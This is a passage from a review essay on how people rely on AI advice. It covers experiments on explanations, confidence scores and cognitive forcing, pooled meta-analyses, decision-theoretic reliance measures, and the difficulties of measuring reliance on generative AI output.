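| The errors are independent | 49 | 26 | 16 | 9 | 91 |
| They share no errors | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 100 |

In the first row, following the classifier every time is the best policy, so no explanation or score could raise the result above 75. In the other two rows, good judgment about when to switch adds 16 or 25 points.

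The income task may not have been close to the first row. Zhang and colleagues inferred the overlap from accuracy in each band, but two parties can do badly on the same group of cases without making the same mistakes. People might have been right in many of the low-confidence disagreements without knowing which ones. In either case, a score for the classifier's uncertainty alone would not have helped them much, because they also needed to know how likely they were to be right themselves.

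### How a large accuracy gap flatters explanations

Zhang and colleagues criticized an experiment on deceptive reviews for the accuracy gap between the classifier (87%) and people (51%). That experiment, reported in Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), had 80 crowd workers in each condition, who each judged 20 hotel reviews.

Highlighting the words that mattered most to the classifier, without giving its answer, improved people's accuracy slightly. Showing them the answer raised their accuracy by about 21% in relative terms, to roughly 62%. Also stating that the classifier was 87% accurate brought the gain to about 46%, for an accuracy of roughly 75%. Showing an explanation with the answer, instead of the accuracy statement, worked about as well.

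When the classifier is this much more accurate than people, any increase in switching to its answers raises scores. If the errors were independent, a person and the classifier would disagree on about half the reviews, and the classifier would be right in about 87% of those disagreements. Lai and Tan came close to showing this when they varied the accuracy figure that participants saw. People followed the classifier more when they saw a figure, even a low one, than when they saw none.

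Lai and Tan also report that people trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones, even though they came to accept more of both. People may have had some ability to spot mistakes, which the explanations did not improve. Alufaisan et al. (2021) found this combination in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*. AI predictions tended to make people more accurate, and people could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but explanations did not measurably improve that ability.

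In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found accuracy gaps throughout the earlier literature. The table lists five of the studies they examined, including the meal and apartment experiments.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews, Lai and Tan | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Deceptive hotel reviews, a later study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
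| Income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every row, people were more accurate with the AI than without it, but the AI alone was more accurate still. Bansal and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together score higher than either does alone.

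### People and AI with equal accuracy

To give complementary performance a better chance, Bansal and colleagues chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks, with around 100 people in each condition. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set, and people in pilot studies were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. The third task used 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

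With accuracies this close, trusting the AI more doesn't help by itself. If the errors on the book reviews were independent, the AI would be right in about half of disagreements, so switching to its answer at random would gain nothing. The payment scheme also discouraged people from copying the AI. On the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, but the AI was right 84% of the time, so they couldn't earn it by accepting every answer.

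One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and confidence score. The remaining groups saw an explanation as well as the answer and score. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, and others also gave the case for the second most likely answer. For the reviews, the researchers used LIME to choose which words to highlight. For the logic questions, they used short written arguments because they found no automatic method that could produce reasonable ones.

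People achieved complementary performance in all three tasks, meaning that they were more accurate with the AI's help than either they or the AI were alone. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. The same help raised people's accuracy by a relative 2.2% on the book reviews and 20.1% on the logic questions. The book reviews left less room for improvement because they included fewer cases that people found hard and the AI got right.

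Explanations did not measurably increase these gains. On the beer reviews, people who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88% of the time (p = 0.24 for the difference). Poor explanations don't seem to be the cause, since highlights chosen by one of the researchers worked no better than LIME's.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. One of the book reviews shows how an explanation can mislead people. The review was negative overall, but the AI called it positive with 62.7% confidence. An explanation highlighted the most positive sentence, so a reader in a hurry could miss the negative ending.

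The book reviews are an exception, because explaining the AI's answer there made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the reviews were obvious enough to make people wary. About 30% of the people who described their strategy for the book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the logic questions. Each set of reviews contained only eight AI mistakes. The conclusion that explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice therefore rests on two of the three tasks and a small number of wrong answers.

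Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence. People saw only the case for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and also saw the case against when it was low. This made people agree with the AI less often in low-confidence cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. As in the income experiment, people who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves.

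The confidence score was hard for the explanations to beat. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. Some participants based a simple rule on the score. One wrote of the AI, which the researchers had named Marvin, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." Of the sampled participants who saw explanations, 42% said they had used them, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

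This experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer alone, so explanations might still help people who have no confidence score. Participants also saw the AI's answer before working out their own, so the results can't show who would have been right without help. The benefit also seems to depend on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed the sentiment data along with data from an experiment on deceptive text. Explanations reliably improved decisions about deceptive text, but the two tasks differed greatly in how much explanations could improve on decisions made without them.

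### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

People need to know something about a subject to judge an AI's reasons, so Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared tasks on two subjects. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

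Each participant judged 32 cases, giving a first answer, seeing the model's prediction and then giving a final answer. One group saw no explanations. The others saw one of four kinds:

- the importance of each attribute to the model in general
- the contribution of each attribute to this prediction
- similar cases from the past
- a counterfactual, which shows how the case would have to differ for the model to change its answer

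Wang and Yin judged explanations by whether they helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these. On the reoffending task, showing the contributions of individual attributes met more of the criteria than the other explanations did. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust calibration, although many researchers consider them close to how people explain decisions to each other. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a longer version of the work, reports that attribute contributions also have an advantage on familiar subjects when the model is more complex.

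Knowledge plausibly helps, but two tasks are not enough to isolate its effect. Crime and forestry differ in many other ways, and the participants' greater knowledge of crime was only self-reported. Most people have opinions about who reoffends, and an explanation that matches a mistaken opinion could make them trust a wrong prediction.

Explanations can also help by giving people something to check against the case in front of them. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, 501 people decided whether to pick mushrooms with help from an AI classifier. Some saw which parts of the photo had influenced the AI, some saw similar examples, and some saw the visual concepts the AI had detected. The similar examples improved decisions most. The effects varied by mushroom, and explanations seemed to work particularly well when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification. This fits the earlier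 meal experiment, where similar examples also helped people catch the AI's errors.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Even an informative explanation helps only if people read it carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead act on a general impression of how competent the AI is, so an explanation may raise trust just by being there. As a remedy, the researchers borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine. These interrupt a quick decision and make the person think, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs do for doctors.

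In the experiment, 199 participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavor. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements, with figures for flavor and carbohydrates. It was right about the main carbohydrate source 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize that ingredient, so an attentive person could notice that, for example, rice was missing from the list.

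Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a confidence statement when the AI was uncertain. The rest had one of three forcing functions, which required them to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

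| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made it when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing reduced overreliance in the first choice from 64% to 48%, and when the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient three times as often as they did without forcing. But they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Forcing did not improve results over all meals. Three of the twelve scored meals in each block had wrong advice, so we can infer from the table that accuracy on the other nine fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have prevented some overreliance but caused a little underreliance.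 This is worthwhile if following wrong advice is especially harmful, but not if all mistakes are equally harmful.

Buçinca and colleagues also stress that people disliked the designs that protected them best. Participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. However, average ratings differed little between forcing and simple explanations. On five-point scales, trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 with simple explanations, and willingness to use the system was 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant. People rated the system as significantly more complex with forcing (2.95 against 2.64).

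Another possible drawback is that forcing helps some people more than others. The researchers measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best replacements from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among people who scored low, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups gained about equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The evidence for unequal benefit therefore comes mainly from the harder choice, which few people in either group got right.

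The second forcing function, answering before seeing the AI's answer, is standard in experiments on reliance. Those experiments may therefore understate how much people overrely on AI in ordinary use, where the advice often appears first. This experiment can't show by how much, because the three forcing functions did not differ significantly from each other.

Interactive explanations do not seem to have the same effect as forcing. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared them with static explanations on three tasks. With interactive explanations, people agreed with wrong predictions about as often and were no more accurate, but on two of the tasks they were more likely to find the AI useful.

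### Confidence scores that are wrong

Confidence scores did better than explanations in the income experiment, and adding explanations to the scores gave no further benefit in Bansal and colleagues' study. In both cases, the researchers had made sure that the scores were accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct the scores for the reviews because the neural network's original confidence did not match how often it was right. This problem is common in neural networks, and a user who sees only the scores cannot easily detect it.

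*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) tested how people respond to miscalibrated confidence scores that are left uncorrected. Only 26% of people with an overconfident AI and 29% of those with an underconfident AI recognized the miscalibration. Most thought the scores were about right. People adopted 70% of the overconfident AI's suggestions, compared with 57% of a well-calibrated AI's. The rate of overreliance was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well-calibrated one, but trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

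Confident mistakes can also make people trust an AI too little. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confidently wrong answers lowered trust over many later interactions and made people work less well with the AI. When only one type of question had misleading confidence scores, people lost trust mainly in answers to that type. Case-by-case calibration requires this kind of learning, though people were slow to regain trust.

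People missed overconfidence in one study but reacted strongly to it in the other. A likely explanation is that a single confident mistake is easy to notice and remember, whereas judging whether scores around 80% are too high requires tracking how often the AI was right over many cases.

People also have to compare the AI's confidence with their own. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer should usually defer to an AI with 75% confidence in a different one, if both figures are accurate. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that people whose confidence did not match their correctness relied on the AI inappropriately more often, whether or not the AI's confidence was accurate. When both the person's and the AI's confidence were inaccurate, people rarely made the right final decision. Displaying the AI's confidence reduced overreliance in this study but increased underreliance, whereas in the income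 experiment the scores made people switch to the AI's answer more often overall. Whether scores increase or decrease reliance probably depends on how reliable people would have assumed the AI to be without them.

### What people are told and what they experience

People learn about an AI from descriptions of it and from using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a preregistered study of 418 people chosen to represent the British population. Participants evaluated an AI that looked for melanoma in photos of skin. For each photo, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how similar the photo was to the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

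Before the rating task, one group of participants saw no examples of the AI's output. A second group saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and learned about a serious limitation: slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the prediction a great deal. Each participant then saw 15 predictions from one of five sets, which differed in how often the AI was right. For each prediction, they rated their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. Those who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

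The group that learned about the limitation trusted the predictions more, averaging about 73, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples. Openness about a fault may have made the system seem more honest, or the extra information may have made it seem more familiar. Trust in the predictions in the other groups did not differ reliably from either of these two, and whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. On a general trust questionnaire, the gap between the first two groups disappeared after the researchers accounted for participants' prior attitudes and knowledge.

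Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more for calibration than the introductions they were given. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and benchmarks of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the set that person saw. On average, the set explained 30.6% of the variation in this distance for ratings of trust, and the introductions explained a further 3.2%.

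These figures probably exaggerate the influence of experience. If everyone had rated every prediction 70, the distances would still have varied from set to set, because the AI's accuracy varied. The set would then have explained all of the variation even though nobody had learned anything. The ratings themselves don't have this problem. The set explained 6.4% of their variation and the introduction explained a further 5.4%, so the two influences were much closer than the distances suggested.

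Participants also had little chance to learn from experience, because the researchers didn't tell them which predictions were right. In the income and review experiments, people found out after every case whether the prediction was right. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, but their statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable results. The study therefore does not show whether feedback would have helped.

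The three ratings were highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so people may have been reporting one overall impression of each prediction. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, and trust ratings are poor predictors of what people do with advice. Someone who rated a melanoma prediction 73 might still have gone to a doctor regardless of the prediction.

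## What reviews and theories make of the classifier results

Many experiments on explanations had too few participants to detect a moderate benefit, so some researchers have pooled results across experiments. Others have proposed theories of why the explanations so rarely helped.

### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting input from an AI.

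They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a negative number means people and AI together did worse than the comparison.

| Group of results | Number | Compared with the better of the two alone | Compared with people alone |
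|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI better than people | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| People better than AI | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Deciding between options or estimating a number | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | +0.62 |
| No explanation shown | 228 | −0.21 | +0.65 |

People did better with an AI than without one, but on average the pair did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. In one of the experiments, an AI with 73% accuracy helped people with several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI's own score. On photos of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was more than either scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good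 at a task are also good at judging when to follow an AI. A simpler reason may also be that the person has the final say, so someone who is better than the AI can do as well as they would alone just by ignoring it.

Combining people with AI worked better for creating content than for making decisions (p = 0.006 for the difference), although the gain for creation was not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work often includes routine parts that an AI can fill in, while in most decision tasks the person and the AI each did the whole job. Only three experiments divided the work between them in advance.

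Explanations made almost no difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to emphasize them less. That advice seems too strong for this evidence. The two rows mostly compare different experiments, with different tasks and participants, and each average is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. Explanations could therefore have a small or even moderate benefit that these data don't show.

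*Explain To Decide* (Rogha, 2023) describes a more direct comparison with a similar result. In a 2022 meta-analysis of nine papers, Schemmer and others found that explanations brought no significant improvement over showing people the AI's output alone. Visser and colleagues describe the findings on whether explanations raise trust as mixed.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer analysis that covers generative AI. AI agents find and analyze the studies, and the results update as new papers appear. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis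 exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. As in the earlier experiments with a large accuracy gap, the gain may only mean that people accepted more answers from a better AI.

### What an average can hide

Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine scores from different tasks, but it can make equal improvements look unequal. If an AI raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, *g* is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 10 points and 1.0 when it is 5. The standard deviation depends partly on test length, because luck makes scores vary more on short tests. Some of the pooled experiments used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500.

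An average effect near zero can also result from two real effects that cancel out. When Bansal and colleagues tested people on beer reviews and logic questions, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so a meta-analysis of overall accuracy would show almost no effect.

Pooling measures of reliance would be harder still, because researchers use the same words for different behavior. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the traditional view of appropriate reliance and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two used a "dominance" view, which classifies reliance by whether the AI's influence on a person was helpful or harmful. If someone gives a wrong answer, then sees correct advice and adopts it, that counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the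 dominance view. Adding up reports of overreliance from both kinds of study would therefore count some helpful uses of advice as failures.

The studies in the review also tested very different remedies, from explanations to second opinions. Seven studies reported more appropriate reliance, five reported less appropriate reliance, and six reported no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, so the review provides little evidence about how experts respond.

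### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice and that people check an AI's answer only when being right is worth the effort. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier, and it should help most on hard tasks.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in pilot studies. Its explanation was a line drawn from the start of the maze to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

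The first study used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers on the medium mazes than on the small ones. The drawn path made no clear difference to this overreliance on either size, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium mazes. On the large mazes it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy.

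In the second study, some people saw the path as a written list of moves, such as "left, up, right", which gave the same information as the drawn path but was harder to use. People accepted more wrong answers with the list than with the drawn path, and about as many as with no explanation. In the third study, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made mistakes very obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

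The last two studies tested the effect of benefits. In the first, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the second, 76 people chose repeatedly between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and fewer credits for one that also had an explanation. The credits they would give up measured how much they valued the explanation. They valued the drawn path about 19 credits more than the written list, and about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones.

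The account fits several of the classifier results. In the meal experiment, people caught fewer errors with the explanation that seemed harder to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study were too easy to judge for explanations to save much work, and that the written arguments for the logic questions were too hard to follow. Cognitive forcing also fits, because it makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking.

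This account fits less well when explanations do harm. If it is right, people who find an explanation too hard to check should ignore it and do no worse than people who never saw it. But on the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw explanations did worse than those who didn't when the AI was wrong. To fit these results, the account needs an extra assumption, perhaps that a glance at an explanation is enough to persuade people. Researchers can also make the account fit almost any failure afterwards by calling the task too easy or the explanation too hard. To test it on a new task, they would have to measure the effort of checking separately, as the credit study tried to do.

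### Whether people can verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. A path through a maze is unusual in allowing this, because anyone who follows it can see whether the answer is right. A feature attribution leaves the reader to judge the answer without such a check. Fok and Weld argue that this difference explains the results.

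They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by this criterion. In 24 cases, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. People and AI failed to achieve complementary performance in 21 of these, and in the other three it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed anything. People and AI achieved complementary performance in all five cases where people could verify the answer.

The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, while many of the failures involved predicting things like income, crime or prices. Sorting explanations into two groups also hides differences of degree, which Fok and Weld acknowledge elsewhere. For example, the similar meals did not prove what was in a dish, but they gave people something to compare it with.

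Fok and Weld give two reasons why an explanation of a classifier's reasoning is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Sensible reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer, as with the misleading book review, and a person who notices bad reasoning may reject an answer that is correct. Some answers also can't be checked. For example, nothing in a defendant's profile can settle whether that person will reoffend.

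However, Wang and Yin's reoffending experiment fits the theory poorly, because attribute contributions helped there even though nobody could verify the predictions. Fok and Weld can reply that people still did not achieve complementary performance. Even so, an explanation may help people judge how much to trust a model without letting them check its answer, as confidence scores did in the income experiment.

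*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a more favorable result from medicine. Radiologists identified lung lesions with higher precision when using explainable AI than when using an AI that gave no explanation, meaning that a larger share of the lesions they reported were real. Both theories would predict a benefit, because an explanation that marks a suspicious area shows a radiologist where to look. However, the researchers had planned to judge performance by other measures and added precision later, which weakens the evidence.

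The maze studies help distinguish the two theories. As the cost-benefit account predicts, a larger bonus reduced overreliance, even though it did not change what people could verify. The written directions contained everything needed to verify the answer but did not help, because following them was too much work. This result is consistent with Fok and Weld's account, which treats verification as a matter of degree that depends on effort. Verifiability then seems to be one factor in how much effort checking takes.

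Fok and Weld also propose a test in which people decide which of a maze's three exits is closest. They expect a path to the AI's chosen exit to be little help, because it would not show that the other exits are farther away. They expect an explanation that draws the shortest path to each exit to lead to complementary performance. Because the task would stay the same, this test would provide better evidence than comparing mazes with income predictions.

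### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Two loan applicants may have identical records and get the same prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. Nobody could have known which prediction to accept. Fok and Weld propose calling reliance appropriate when a person follows whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's.

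Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn a similar idea into a measure. Their "reliance level" is the switch fraction, counted over disagreements only and written as a probability:

$$\gamma=\Pr\left[a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}\right]$$

Here *a* is the final answer, *y*ᴬᴵ is the AI's answer and *y*ᴴ is what the person would have answered alone. Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and chooses the better one. They then split the person's shortfall into two parts:

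$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^{m}(\gamma)}{R-R_{\varnothing}}\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^{m}(\gamma)-B}{R-R_{\varnothing}}$$

*R* is the ideal decision-maker's expected score, and *B* is the person's. *R*∅ is the better of the scores from always following the AI and always following oneself. *R*ᵐ(γ) is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as this person does. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too much or too little overall, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

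In an invented example, a person and a classifier each give 100 cases one of two possible labels. They agree in 60 cases and are right in 51 of them. They disagree in 20 ordinary cases, where the classifier is right 16 times, and in 20 unusual ones, where it is right 6 times. The person then switches to the classifier's label in 15 of the ordinary disagreements and 10 of the unusual ones, picked at random within each group.

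| Decision-maker | Follows the classifier in ordinary disagreements | Follows it in unusual disagreements | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the classifier (*R*∅) | 20 | 20 | 73 |
| Ideal (*R*) | 20 | 0 | 81 |
| Ideal, but must follow it 25 times (*R*ᵐ) | 20 | 5 | 79 |
| The person (*B*) | 15 | 10 | 74 |

The reliance loss is (81 − 79)/8, or 0.25, and the discrimination loss is (79 − 74)/8, or 0.625. The person follows the classifier too often, 25 times instead of 20, but most of the loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. A general warning to be careful could lower the score further. If the person cut back to 20 by following the classifier a fifth less often in both groups, the expected score would fall from 74 to 73.

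Guo and colleagues found this pattern in Bansal and colleagues' logic questions. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker scored only slightly higher than someone who always followed the classifier, so no explanation could have produced much complementary performance.

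These calculations depend on an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could know. Almost every question or review is unique, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on any particular one. Guo and colleagues' main method uses the actual outcomes, which makes the ideal decision-maker look better than anyone could be and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases and reached the same conclusions.

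An ideal decision-maker learns nothing from an explanation beyond what the case and the AI's answer show, because they already know how the AI's answers relate to the truth. Explanations can therefore help only because real people know less or find the information hard to use, which fits the cost-benefit account. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people see when the AI is likely to be right, not just describe how it reached its answer. The income experiment partly supports this, since confidence scores, unlike Shapley values, improved people's switching, but neither made their final answers more accurate.

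The framework also explains how people can rely on an AI both too little and too much. In the pooled results, when an AI is better than people, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. Many of the same studies also report overreliance, because people accept wrong answers. Someone can do both by rejecting good advice in some cases and accepting bad advice in others. The two losses measure how much this reduces performance, but they do not explain why people fail to tell the cases apart.

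## Which assumptions of the classifier studies fail for generative systems

To split a person's losses this way, researchers need to know what the AI answered, what the person would have answered alone, and which answer was right. This is easy to record when the answer is a label, but much harder when a system writes a page of text or draws a chart.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures of reliance fail for language models because people use the models in long exchanges, the output is complex, and one model serves many purposes. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, adds that a generated text or image contains many decisions, whereas a classifier's label is only one. These reasons involve eight assumptions that held for most classifiers. Different methods depend on different assumptions, so some methods are affected much more than others.

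### A medical summary with a chart

Suppose a doctor asks a generative system to summarize a patient's record in five sentences and chart the patient's kidney function. The table compares the invented output with the record.

| Output | Patient's record |
|---|---|
| "He is 68 and has type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease." | The same |
| "He takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day." | 500 mg twice a day since March |
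| "His kidney function has been broadly stable." | A fall from 58 to 44 over two years |
| "He reported dizziness at his last visit." | The same |
| "His next blood test is due in June." | The same |
| Line chart of kidney function | The same readings, but the chart's axis runs from 0 to 200, so the fall looks slight |
| Nothing about allergies | Allergic to penicillin |

### Many possible outputs, and a new one each time

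Simulation tests, which ask people to predict a model's output, assume a small, fixed set of outputs. With two labels, a random guess is right half the time and every answer is easy to score. Nobody could predict the exact wording of a generated patient summary. A researcher could instead ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the summary will mention an allergy, but the result then depends on which property the researcher chose. Someone who can predict the summary's tone may have no idea whether its doses will be right.

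Calculations based on disagreement also fail for generative systems, because they assume that exactly one side is right. Two summaries of the same patient record can differ in every sentence and both be good, or both omit the patient's allergy.

Feature attribution has a related problem, because it explains a single number, such as the classifier's score for "above". Schneider compares the one bit of information in a yes-or-no label with the thousands or millions of bits in a generated text or image. For the summary, "why this output?" could mean why it gives that dose, why it uses the word "stable", or why the chart's axis goes up to 200, so someone has to choose which of these to explain.

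Many explanation methods also assume that the same input always gives the same output. LIME and counterfactual explanations compare outputs before and after a change to the input, and attribute any difference to the change. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, point out that running a generative system again on the same input may produce the same difference.

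Suppose the system leaves out the allergy in 30% of runs. A researcher sees a summary without it, deletes an old letter from the record and tries again, and the allergy appears. It had a 70% chance of appearing even with the letter in place. To learn whether the letter matters, the researcher has to compare omission rates over many runs. If deleting it lowers the omission rate from 30% to 10%, the expected difference with 20 runs of each version is only about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 100 runs of each, it is about 3.7.

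Varying output also means that knowing the model's error boundary is no longer enough to decide whether to trust it in a given case. The doctor's request produces a summary that includes the allergy in 70% of runs and omits it in the other 30%. Even if she knows these figures exactly, she still has to check the summary in front of her.

### No single moment of decision

The switch fraction, weight of advice, and Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios all depend on the answer a person gives before seeing the advice. The doctor doesn't write a summary before seeing the system's. If researchers made her write one, she would have to do the work she wanted the system to do.

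The doctor is also unlikely to stop after one request. She might ask for a shorter version, add a sentence of her own and then ask whether the dizziness could be a side effect. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such exchanges mix the person's contribution with the model's, so that it is hard to tell where an idea came from. Even if the doctor later deletes the sentence about stable kidney function, having read it may keep her from looking at the readings.

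*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes students as negotiating trust turn by turn in their conversations with generative AI. Many never voiced distrust and just dropped a line of questioning. The study interprets this as a quiet form of trust calibration, though some students may have stopped because they had what they needed. An experiment that records only whether people accept a final answer would miss this behavior in either case.

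### No answer key, and output that is partly right

Measuring overreliance, complementary performance or Guo and colleagues' two losses requires a known correct answer. The dose has one, but "broadly stable" is a judgment that a kidney specialist might call wrong and a doctor treating the patient for a sprained ankle might find good enough. *Controlling Context* (2025), which examines generative AI in circuit design and other high-precision work, notes that the correct answer can depend on how someone will use it. Schneider adds that summaries are hard to score even against reference answers, because people have rated some of the references poorly.

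Most of the older measures also treat an answer as entirely right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues object that people may rely on a word, a sentence or the general direction of a text while rejecting the rest. The students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* often accepted the structure of a response but not its specifics.

Suppose the doctor corrects the dose and accepts everything else. The table shows how much she overrelied on the system under four plausible scoring rules.

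| What the researcher scores | Faulty items | Faulty items she accepted | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole output, with any edit counted as rejection | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The whole output, with any remaining fault counted as acceptance | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Each sentence | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Each sentence, the chart and the missing allergy | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Her behavior is the same in every row. If the researcher also decides that "broadly stable" is acceptable, the third figure drops from 50% to 0%. Two studies could therefore report very different rates of overreliance even if people behaved the same way in both.

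### Many tasks, several media and built-in reasons

People in the classifier experiments repeated one narrow task, so they could learn where the classifier tended to fail or judge it by a single accuracy figure. A doctor may use the same generative system to summarize records, write to patients and think about changing jobs. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that success means something different in each of these uses, and personal advice may have no agreed standard.

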